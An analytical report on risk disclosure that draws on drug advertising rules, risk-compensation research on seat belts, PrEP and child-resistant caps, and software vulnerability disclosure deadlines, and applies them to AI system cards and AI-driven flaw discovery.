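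The US government wants drug companies to disclose more about risks in their advertising. Since 1997, they have been able to mention the main risks in a television advertisement and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. In September 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, called this a loophole that companies had used to conceal critical safety risks. The FDA sent drug companies thousands of warning letters and began work on a rule to end the practice. It expects to publish its proposal in December 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Adequate Provision Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising*.

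Advertisements would then have to include a full summary of the drug's risks. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) suggests this could make them so long that companies could no longer afford to broadcast them. If Sivanathan and Kakkar are right, longer lists might also make viewers less worried. The rule could therefore reduce demand for drugs by driving advertisements off the air, without improving anyone's understanding of the risks.

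### What carries over to AI

The drug research supports the view that disclosure works best when someone can act on it, and also indicates that the action should be simple. OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier meets this standard fairly well, while a general disclaimer meets it poorly.

AI firms often advise customers to have a person check the model's work. This is a request for monitoring, and the FDA had the least success with requests of that kind, even though doctors have professional duties and can be sued. A firm that counts on such checks when it estimates its model's residual risk probably underestimates that risk, unless it has evidence that customers carry them out.

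Warnings can also make people too cautious. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that causes 10 serious errors a year and prevents 40. If the developer publishes a frank account of the 10 errors and the hospital stops using the tool, the hospital will have 30 more serious errors a year. Or it might switch to a rival's tool that makes just as many mistakes but whose developer hasn't disclosed them. The FDA reduces the risk of this kind of switching by usually requiring a boxed warning for every drug in a class, although a safer drug may then carry a warning that its own risks don't justify. An AI firm that discloses risks voluntarily can't make its competitors do the same.

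The largest difference is that the FDA can reject a drug, limit its approved uses or take it off the market, so a drug label describes only the risks of products the agency has decided to allow. The FDA can also require a precaution before a patient gets a drug. Gianutsos gives the example of clozapine, an antipsychotic that can dangerously reduce a patient's white blood cells. For years, under a programme called "No Blood, No Drug", patients who skipped the blood test didn't get the drug. Conditions like this can put people off treatment, as the antidepressant refills did, but they don't depend on a doctor remembering what the label says. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to vetted users is a similar control, but Anthropic imposed it on itself and can lift it.

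## Do warned or protected people take more risks?

A system card usually describes both dangers and safeguards. Reading about the dangers should make people more careful, but reading about the safeguards may lead them to take more risks because they feel better protected, an effect called risk compensation. In a 2000 lecture to an injury-prevention conference, James Hedlund summed up the theory as the idea that people "use up" added safety by acting more riskily.

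### Feeling safer and being safer

The same theory predicts that people will take more care when they feel less safe. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Road deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their old level within about a year (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). The usual explanation is that the unfamiliar roads felt dangerous, so people drove very carefully until they got used to them.

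A warning alone offers no protection, so anyone who takes more risks after reading one must have a reason other than feeling protected. *Give PrEP a chance*, an essay on HIV prevention, distinguishes compensation from disinhibition, in which people stop caring about a risk, as some do when drunk. A driver can compensate for better brakes on the day they are fitted, but normalization of risk takes time because it comes from familiarity.

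The hard case is a card that describes both a danger and the safeguards against it. Its effect probably depends on what the reader already believed. Someone who had never imagined that a chatbot could help make a weapon may be alarmed to learn that Anthropic calls the residual risk "low, but still not negligible", while someone who had worried about it for months may be relieved. Vrolix describes a model by the researcher Klebelsberg in which safety declines when people's sense of safety rises by more than their actual safety. If Klebelsberg is right, a card that exaggerates how well a good safeguard works could leave people worse off than if they had never heard of the safeguard.

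### How much carelessness cancels a safeguard

Suppose a company uses an AI model to write 1,000 letters to customers each month. Four per cent of the letters contain a serious error, and the staff who check them miss a quarter of those errors, so ten bad letters go out. The developer then adds a safeguard that halves the error rate. If nobody changes their behaviour, only five bad letters go out. But the company could get back to ten in several ways:

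| | Letters | Errors made | Share that staff miss | Bad letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1,000 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Safeguard, same behaviour | 1,000 | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Twice as many letters | 2,000 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Staff miss twice as many errors | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Some of each | 1,250 | 25 | 40% | 10 |

If a safeguard removes a share *s* of the harm from each use, total harm returns to its original level once use multiplied by carelessness has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 10 for a safeguard that removes 90% of the harm, 2 for one that removes half, and 1.25 for one that removes 20%. In the last case, a 25% increase in carelessness is enough to cancel the benefit, even if use stays the same.

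Writing more letters is also better than checking them badly, even if the same number of errors get out, because a company that doubles its output gets 1,000 more letters written.

If people do compensate for a safeguard by taking more risks, they will usually cancel only part of its benefit. To measure how much, researchers can compare the actual reduction in harm with the reduction they would expect if everyone behaved exactly as before, which the traffic-research site Science Serving Society calls the engineering change. If the safeguard should have cut the bad letters from ten to five but cut them only to six, behaviour has cancelled a fifth of the benefit.

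Health economists have done similar calculations for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs that protect people from HIV. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* considers a case in which PrEP prevents 64% of infections but users' exposure to HIV rises by an arbitrarily chosen 20%. Infections then fall to 43.2% of their original level instead of 36%. Exposure would have to rise by almost 180% to cancel out the reduction in infections.

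### Peltzman and the safer car

The modern argument began with the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, and steering columns that absorbed the force of a crash. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and compared that with the actual number. He concluded that regulation had "not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). Fewer of the dead were drivers, but more were pedestrians, and accidents that damaged property had increased.

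Peltzman's explanation was that drivers trade safety against what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and inattention. A padded dashboard makes speeding less dangerous to the driver, so the driver speeds more. The padding doesn't protect pedestrians, who still face the faster car. The theory doesn't predict how much of the safety gain this extra risk-taking will cancel. In his longer report, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking, which is a much weaker claim than saying the rules had saved nobody.

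Other researchers soon disputed the result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and the federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the data to 1981 and controlled for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. It found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no risk compensation.

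Peltzman had no unregulated drivers to compare with the regulated ones, because the rules applied to the whole country. This weakens his conclusion, which depended on a forecast of how many people would have died on the roads without the rules. Forecasts that included different factors gave different answers.

### Seat belts and the people outside the car

Seat-belt laws are easier to study because governments introduced them at different times. A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40% to 50%, but it doesn't protect cyclists or pedestrians. If belted drivers become reckless, more cyclists and pedestrians should die once a law takes effect.

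Some early studies found that protected drivers took more risks. Britain made seat belts compulsory on January 31, 1983. According to Vrolix, Harvey and Durbin analysed monthly figures up to the end of 1984 and found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They added that something else could have caused the increases. In the United States, Evans and Graham found that seat belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%. In states where the police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

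Even if belts caused all of those extra deaths, the laws would still have saved many lives, because most people who die on American roads are in cars. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. An 8% reduction among occupants would save 2,800 lives, and a 10% increase among everyone else would mean 500 more deaths, less than a fifth of the number saved.

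Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, doubted that the extra deaths were real. They had data on belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997. Some earlier researchers had used such data but overlooked that people are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, which makes belts appear to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav avoided this error by looking only at changes in belt use that came from new laws. A law that let the police stop drivers just for being unbelted raised use by about 22 percentage points, and a weaker law raised it by about 11.

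Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year, and they found no statistically significant effect on people outside cars. When they repeated some of the earlier analyses without their correction, they found the same signs of compensation, which disappeared when they restored it.

Seat belts saved fewer lives than the government had expected. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, compared with the official figure of 5,536. Belted drivers taking more risks doesn't seem to explain the gap, because reckless driving should also have killed more pedestrians. Another reason may be that cautious people, who have fewer crashes anyway, are the most likely to obey a new law.

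Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these results in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and added 22 more years of data. In their main analysis, the stronger laws reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9% and had no effect on deaths outside cars. Some alternative versions found an increase in deaths outside cars. For example, when the researchers weighted states by population, these deaths rose in most versions after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stronger. So it remains possible that wearing a seatbelt leads drivers to take slightly more risks.

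These studies all cover whole states or countries. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests of car-safety policies have found some compensation, but they relied on totals of this kind, which can't show whether the drivers who gained protection were the ones who took more risks. Experiments on individuals can show this. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment in which people who never normally wore seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they did without belts. They weren't used to belts, so they may have noticed the protection much more than someone who has worn one for years.

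The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they reach it. A safety device would then do no lasting good unless it also changed the target. The seat-belt results are strong evidence against this theory. Some writers nevertheless define compensation as behaviour that cancels the whole benefit of a protection, for example in *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish paper on PrEP. By that definition, a person whose riskier behaviour cancels a tenth of the benefit is not compensating at all, which makes the term much less useful.

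### Medicine bottles that children can't open

In 1972, the FDA required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in 1984 that the caps had no significant effect on the rate at which young children poisoned themselves with aspirin. Poisonings from painkillers as a whole had risen, from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Viscusi attributed 47% of the increase to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972, and estimated that the caps had led to about 3,500 extra poisonings a year. (Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reprints his conclusion but wrongly presents the 3,500 poisonings as deaths.)

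Viscusi called parents' response to child-resistant caps the lulling effect. He argued that parents assumed the caps had solved the problem and became careless with medicines in general, including those without the new caps. Some also left the caps off because they were hard to open. Peltzman had described drivers who knowingly traded safety for speed, but Viscusi thought there were too many poisonings to be explained by such rational choices, and that parents had misjudged the danger.

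This evidence is inconclusive because the unexplained shift in 1972 could have come from something else that changed around then, such as how often parents reported poisonings. Viscusi found a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products, which makes a coincidence less likely, but a change in reporting could have affected the figures for all of these products.

If lulling does happen, it could be a greater danger for AI users than deliberate compensation. Someone who reads that Fable blocks risky requests in biology might assume that Anthropic has also checked what it tells people about their medicines. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* raises a similar worry about search engines that could detect illness from what people type. The paper argues, without testing it, that if a company announced such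 screening, people might put off seeing a doctor because they expected the search engine to alert them. Yet only about 16% of users searched for their symptoms before their diagnosis, so the system could not have alerted most of them.

### HIV drugs and vaccines

Researchers can test risk compensation with randomized trials of PrEP. The trials that showed the drugs worked were poorly suited to this because they used placebos. Participants who don't know whether they are taking the real drug have less reason to feel protected.

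In *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) enrolled 544 men at 13 English clinics. All had recently had anal sex with another man without using a condom. About half got pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) immediately and the rest had to wait a year, and everyone was told which group they were in. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group, a reduction of 86% after allowing for the length of follow-up (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%).

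The researchers also compared the two groups' rates of other sexually transmitted infections. PrEP doesn't prevent gonorrhoea, so a higher rate among the men on PrEP would have suggested that they were taking more risks. The researchers detected no difference, though some of the men on PrEP did seem to be taking more risks because they were protected. But the men's behaviour had less room to get riskier, because they were already taking a lot of risks, and nearly two-thirds had had a sexually transmitted infection in the previous year.

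Sex workers have a financial reason to take more risks when they are protected from HIV, because clients pay more for sex without a condom. In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar to an early or a later offer of PrEP, medicine that reduces the risk of HIV infection. Three to eight months after the early offers, the women who had received them were 11 percentage points more likely than the later group to report having used condoms with all of their last three clients (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 21.2). But the analysis covered only 308 of the 500 women, and some may have exaggerated their condom use.

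Observational studies are less reassuring. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users in Madrid for two years. They used condoms less, but had no more partners and took no more recreational drugs than before. A review of research in West and Central Africa, *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, also found signs of risk compensation. It is hard to tell whether PrEP caused these changes, because people who intend to stop using condoms have a good reason to start PrEP. Still, Toh and colleagues note that compensation seems more common in recent research, perhaps because more people now know how well PrEP works. The English trial enrolled its last participant in April 2014, when the men had less reason to be confident in PrEP.

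Results from the covid pandemic are also mixed. For *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19*, Desrichard, Moussaoui and Ofosu (2022) interviewed 765 British people before and after vaccination began. Vaccinated people didn't give up precautions any faster than unvaccinated people. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* found no overall link between a person's own vaccination and risk-taking, but people took more risks as vaccination spread through the population. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that any risk compensation for masks was "at best partial".

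The finding about vaccination in the population is the most relevant to system cards. Hardly anyone reads the cards, but many people may come to believe that AI companies are dealing with the risks, and so relax.

### When people are likely to compensate

Hedlund, as summarized by Vrolix, proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely: people notice the protection, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to change it. Car brakes meet all four. The driver feels them work, feels safer, wants to arrive sooner, and knows that the police rarely enforce the speed limit strictly.

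| Condition | AI user likely to compensate | AI user unlikely to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the protection | Sees a "sources checked" label on every answer | Never hears about a change in how the developer trained the model |
| Is affected by it | Relies on the model for facts | Has no interest in the weapons information that a filter blocks |
| Has a motive | Could finish an hour earlier by not checking | Enjoys doing the checking |
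| Is free to change | Works alone | Needs a colleague to sign off every answer |

Research on cars suggests that drivers take more risks in response to devices that prevent crashes, such as antilock brakes, than to those that reduce injuries, such as airbags. Drivers notice how their brakes perform whenever they drive, but an airbag does nothing until a crash. A lower error rate in an AI model is like better brakes, because users notice it every day, while protection against a rare catastrophe is more like an airbag. People are therefore more likely to stop checking a model's facts because it makes fewer errors than to start doing something dangerous because a company has improved its defences against biological weapons.

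The carelessness may harm someone other than the person who saved time by it. A customer who receives an unchecked letter is in much the same position as the pedestrian.

### From reading a card to using a model

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short document helps people understand an AI system's risks and benefits. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognized shoppers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Participants read a full report about one system and a brief illustrated card about the other, and after each they wrote an email recommending or opposing the system.

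Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 for quality of argument, without knowing which document each writer had used.

| | Grade with the report | Grade with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

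Everyone did better with the card, and in less time. Members of the public with a card wrote better emails than experts with a report. This gives some support for asking firms to publish short summaries of their system cards, although some participants thought the card too simple for a complex decision. But nobody in the experiment used either system, and the researchers didn't measure trust or risk-taking, so we don't know whether people who explain a risk well in an email would still ignore it at work.

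Bogucka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than short ones. But the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. If the same is true of system cards, a 200-page card could reassure people partly because they can't follow it.

Finding out whether a card changes behaviour would require watching people use the model. In a suitable experiment, researchers could give several thousand office workers the same model and a series of routine tasks, and plant errors in some of its answers. Before starting, each worker would read one of four notices, assigned at random:

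- a neutral description of the model
- a warning that it sometimes invents facts
- a statement that a new safeguard catches half of these inventions
- both the warning and the statement about the safeguard

The researchers would count how many answers each person checked, how many planted errors they missed, and how much work they gave the model when they could choose. If the compensation theory is right, people who read only about the safeguard should check less than those who read the neutral description, and people who read only the warning should check more. The group that read both would most resemble readers of a real system card, and its behavior is hard to predict.

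Half of the people who read about the safeguard should get a model that doesn't have it. Otherwise people might check less only because they saw fewer errors. The tasks would have to be harmless, and the researchers would explain the deception afterwards. Some of the planted errors should also be of a kind the safeguard was never meant to catch, such as arithmetic mistakes. If people who had read about the safeguard missed more of those too, that would be evidence that reading about it had lulled them.

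The experiment would need to be large. Suppose people normally miss 25% of errors and the researchers want to detect a rise to 30%. With one planted error per person, they would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. More errors per person would reduce that number. The experiment should also run for several months, because participants may be careful only at first, as the Swedish drivers were.

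## Do firms fix flaws sooner when the flaws are public? Evidence from software security

The research on drugs and cars is mostly about how users respond. Software security has better evidence about how makers respond, because researchers can compare the date a flaw became public with the date the company released a patch to fix it. Companies seem to fix public flaws sooner. But publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and security researchers have argued for over thirty years about how long to wait before publishing.

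### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early 1990s, people who found a security flaw usually told the software maker or CERT, a coordination centre. Carnegie Mellon University had set up CERT in 1988 after a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. CERT kept the details of a flaw secret until there was a fix, so makers had little reason to hurry, and finders complained that nobody acted on their reports.

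From 1993, some people who found software flaws posted them to a public mailing list called Bugtraq, often with enough detail for anyone to exploit them. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, thought embarrassment would force companies to write safer software. Opponents thought it mainly helped attackers. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, quote one opponent, Scott Blake: "As soon as you tell one person, you have tipped the balance".

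Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the flaw once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Early deadlines varied. CERT chose 45 days in 2000, and an industry group recommended 30. Google (2010) proposed 60 days for critical flaws. It argued that after that long, users were better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected service, and said the deadline wasn't meant to punish slow companies. Google changed the period to 90 days in 2015.

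Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, already used that deadline. Other companies' research teams, including Facebook's in 2020, modelled their policies on Project Zero's, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*, although no law required them to.

### Why not publish at once?

In 2004 the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled the choice of deadline for making a software flaw public. The vendor has to pay for the fix, and a rushed fix costs more. It bears only some of its users' losses from attacks, because angry customers leave, so it typically takes longer to release a patch than would be best for everyone. A deadline can make the vendor act sooner, but the flaw may become public before the patch is ready.

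Suppose fixing a flaw in *t* days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by *t*, so a 60-day fix costs $60,000. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers find it anyway, and $10,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

If the flaw stays secret, the vendor minimizes its cost, 3,600,000/*t* + 250*t*, by fixing the flaw in *t* = 120 days. The best time would be 60 days if all of the users' losses were counted. Once the flaw is public, each day of delay costs the vendor $2,500, so it will take no more than about 38 days in total unless the deadline is later.

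| When the finder publishes | Day of patch | Cost of the fix | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, without a patch | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| After 90 days | 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| After 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| After 20 days | 38 | $95,000 | $199,000 | $294,000 |
| At once | 38 | $95,000 | $379,000 | $474,000 |

Instant disclosure produces the fastest patch but by far the worst result. Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 60 helps because the vendor still meets the deadline. Below 38 days, a shorter deadline no longer speeds up the patch and only leaves users exposed for longer. So even if a study shows that disclosure speeds up patching, users may not be safer.

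### How much faster vendors patch

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a company that tracked flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, patched faster than companies that kept their code private.

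The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), states the main result more precisely. It uses a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor will release a patch at a given moment if it hasn't done so yet. Disclosure raised that chance to nearly two and a half times its previous level, about the same effect as the 137% increase. The researchers also found their results consistent with another public data set. The abstract no longer gives the saving in days.

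For example, suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw is secret. The vendor would have an even chance of releasing a patch within about 34 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 4.74%, that time would fall to about 14 days.

The published flaws were not a random sample, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves. People who post flaws without warning the vendor may tend to find simpler ones, which are quicker to fix. Still, the effect is large and appears in two data sets, so publicity probably makes vendors fix flaws sooner.

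Vendors also usually meet deadlines. Project Zero reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had to publish only 95 of them before users could get a patch (Project Zero, 2019, figures up to July 2025). There is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, but vendors that didn't care about publication would presumably have missed far more deadlines.

In a trial announced by Willis (2025), Project Zero also began naming the vendor and affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Users then know that a problem exists and when to expect more information, while attackers learn much less than they would from a full report.

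### What rivals and shareholders add

Several vendors often have the same flaw because they use the same code. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors and found that the time to patch depended both on rivals with the same flaw and on companies in other markets that shared it. Rivals could matter because a slow vendor looks bad beside a fast one. A company in another market can't take the slow vendor's customers, but its patch may reveal the flaw to attackers, which leaves the slow vendor less time to fix it.

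Telang and Wattal collected 146 announcements of flaws at 18 listed vendors over more than five years, and compared each vendor's share price on the day of the announcement with the price they would have expected without it. The price fell by about 0.6% on average, or $0.86 billion in market value. The fall was about 0.8 percentage points larger when no patch was available. It was also larger when the flaw could expose confidential information.

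Software licences usually limit the vendor's liability, so expected lawsuits don't fully explain these losses. Investors may also have expected the vendor to lose customers or spend more on repairs. But many of the announcements came from leading newspapers, and an obscure flaw reported on a technical website would probably have lowered the share price less.

Investors didn't punish a vendor more when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor found it. This gives little support to the idea that candour itself wins trust. A company still has some reason to disclose its own flaws, because it can announce them together with a patch, whereas an outsider might publish before one is ready.

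Rivals can take advantage of disclosure. Telang and Wattal describe a security company that published a flaw in a competitor's firewall on the day the competitor usually held its annual investor conference. The information may have been accurate and useful to customers, even if the company chose that day for a selfish reason.

### What attackers do with a published flaw

For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, then at the security company Symantec, searched records from 11 million computers for files that exploited known flaws. They reported that the volume of attacks on a flaw could grow by as much as 100,000 times after it was published. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before anyone disclosed them, and these attacks lasted 312 days on average. Secrecy kept most attackers from using these flaws, but the victims of those who did use them had no warning.

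Attackers ignore most published flaws. Microsoft's monthly release for September 2026 covered 975 flaws, three of which attackers had already exploited, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), which reports on research by Talos, the security unit of the networking company Cisco. The October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one. Attackers will have exploited some of the others later, but publishing a flaw is not always a disaster for users.

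### When a company must report its own failure

In most of these cases an outsider can force the company to act. Data breach laws differ because they require a company to tell its customers when it has lost their personal information. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other American states followed within a few years.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these staggered dates in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They compared identity thefts reported to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a law. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts whose cause was known, the laws probably reduced total identity theft by about 2% or less.

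The effect may be small because a company can't take back data once it has been stolen. Customers who receive a notice can watch their bank accounts or block new loans in their name, but many won't. The laws may also have encouraged companies to improve their security to avoid having to send notices. The study can't separate the effect of better security from the effect of customers' precautions. It may also underestimate both, because people who receive a notice are more likely to discover a theft and report it.

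### A hundred thousand flaws

Most of this research was done when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. AI has made finding flaws much easier. By November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published since January, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). (The 2025 figure comes from another tracker, which had a slightly lower count for 2026.) VulnCheck thinks AI is behind most of the increase. It credits Anthropic with only 442 of the flaws, so many other people must be using AI to find them.

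Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed steady. If so, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, from under 700 to about 1,400. Talos found a smaller increase. Published flaws rose by 105% in a year, but additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37%. The two lists use different evidence, and attackers may not have exploited many of the newest flaws yet. By either measure, the number of exploited flaws has grown no faster than the number published.

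Fixing the flaws is now the bottleneck. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by late November and confirmed patches for 629, or about one in eight. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. It also mentions a run of outages in November, at organizations including Apple, Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, which suggested that companies were breaking things in their rush to patch.

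Open-source software often depends on a few maintainers, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he described how curl stopped paying rewards for reporting flaws in February because of false reports written by AI. The reports then improved in quality but kept coming. Each one takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer because they are harder to dismiss. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, it can usually fix it quickly. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reported that in October Google paused its own rewards for reporting flaws in open-source software because its reviewers couldn't keep up.

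Deadlines do little to speed up fixes from a maintainer in this position. A vendor that has put off a fix to save money can hire more engineers, but a volunteer with 50 unread reports has no money to hire anyone and no share price to protect. Being responsible for an unfixed flaw is also less embarrassing when thousands of others are public.

### Whether deadlines can survive

Organizations that set deadlines for fixing flaws are rethinking them. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day deadline was based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. AI can now help write fixes, and different models are increasingly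 likely to find the same flaw.

Project Zero also announced a new policy in November. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the previous one "clearly insufficient". It gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait creates a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also let vendors ask for up to 14 extra days if a patch was nearly ready. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that such decisions are quickly becoming unmanageable.

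Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing its report, down from 45. The disagreement is about which attackers this wait stops. Withholding the report mainly hurts defenders if every serious attacker can read a patch as easily as a written report, but if some attackers still need the report, the wait gives users a few more weeks to install the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that supports Silvanovich, especially for open-source projects, where AI agents can build an attack from public clues before users receive the fix.

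Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, doubts that private reports deserve special treatment. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that secrecy matters much less when maintainers and attackers can use their own models to find the same flaws. This is convincing for flaws that any widely available model can find, but less so for those that only a restricted model such as Mythos can find, because most attackers don't have access to one. Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs people who trust each other, however fast AI works.

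The earlier example shows why the right deadline is now hard to choose. If AI makes a secret flaw easier to rediscover, users might lose $4,000 a day before publication instead of $1,000, and the best deadline would fall from 60 days to 38. But if the backlog also makes it four times as expensive to produce a fix in any given time, the vendor won't patch before day 76, however short the deadline. A 30-day deadline would then leave the flaw public and unpatched for 46 days. A shorter deadline is a good idea only if AI speeds up repairs too.

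Anthropic tries to allow for this. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it includes a suggested patch where it can, agrees a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports, and may grant a 14-day extension to those making progress. But in November, Anthropic admitted that it had missed its 90-day deadline for publishing some serious flaws, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Waiting may have been the kindest and safest choice, but a deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they expect the finder to keep to it.

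Some of the pressure may ease on its own. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Software makers are also getting faster. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Others want governments to do more. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) shares an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, who calls for a coordinated national and international effort to repair software. Since September 11, the EU has required makers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 to 72 hours, as *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes. Those reports go to the authorities, who can help even if the public never reads them.

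So deadlines will probably remain for large vendors, which have the resources to meet them. People who find flaws in small open-source projects may increasingly have to supply a fix along with the report.

### When the firm discloses its own risk and has no patch

A software vendor hurries to fix a flaw because someone else will publish it on a known date. An AI firm writing a system card decides what to admit, how to word it and when to publish, and it has no deadline for fixing the weaknesses it names. The patching studies are therefore better evidence about problems that outsiders find in AI models than about problems that firms disclose themselves. Breach notification is a closer comparison in this respect, because the company also has to report its own failure, and its measured effect was much smaller.

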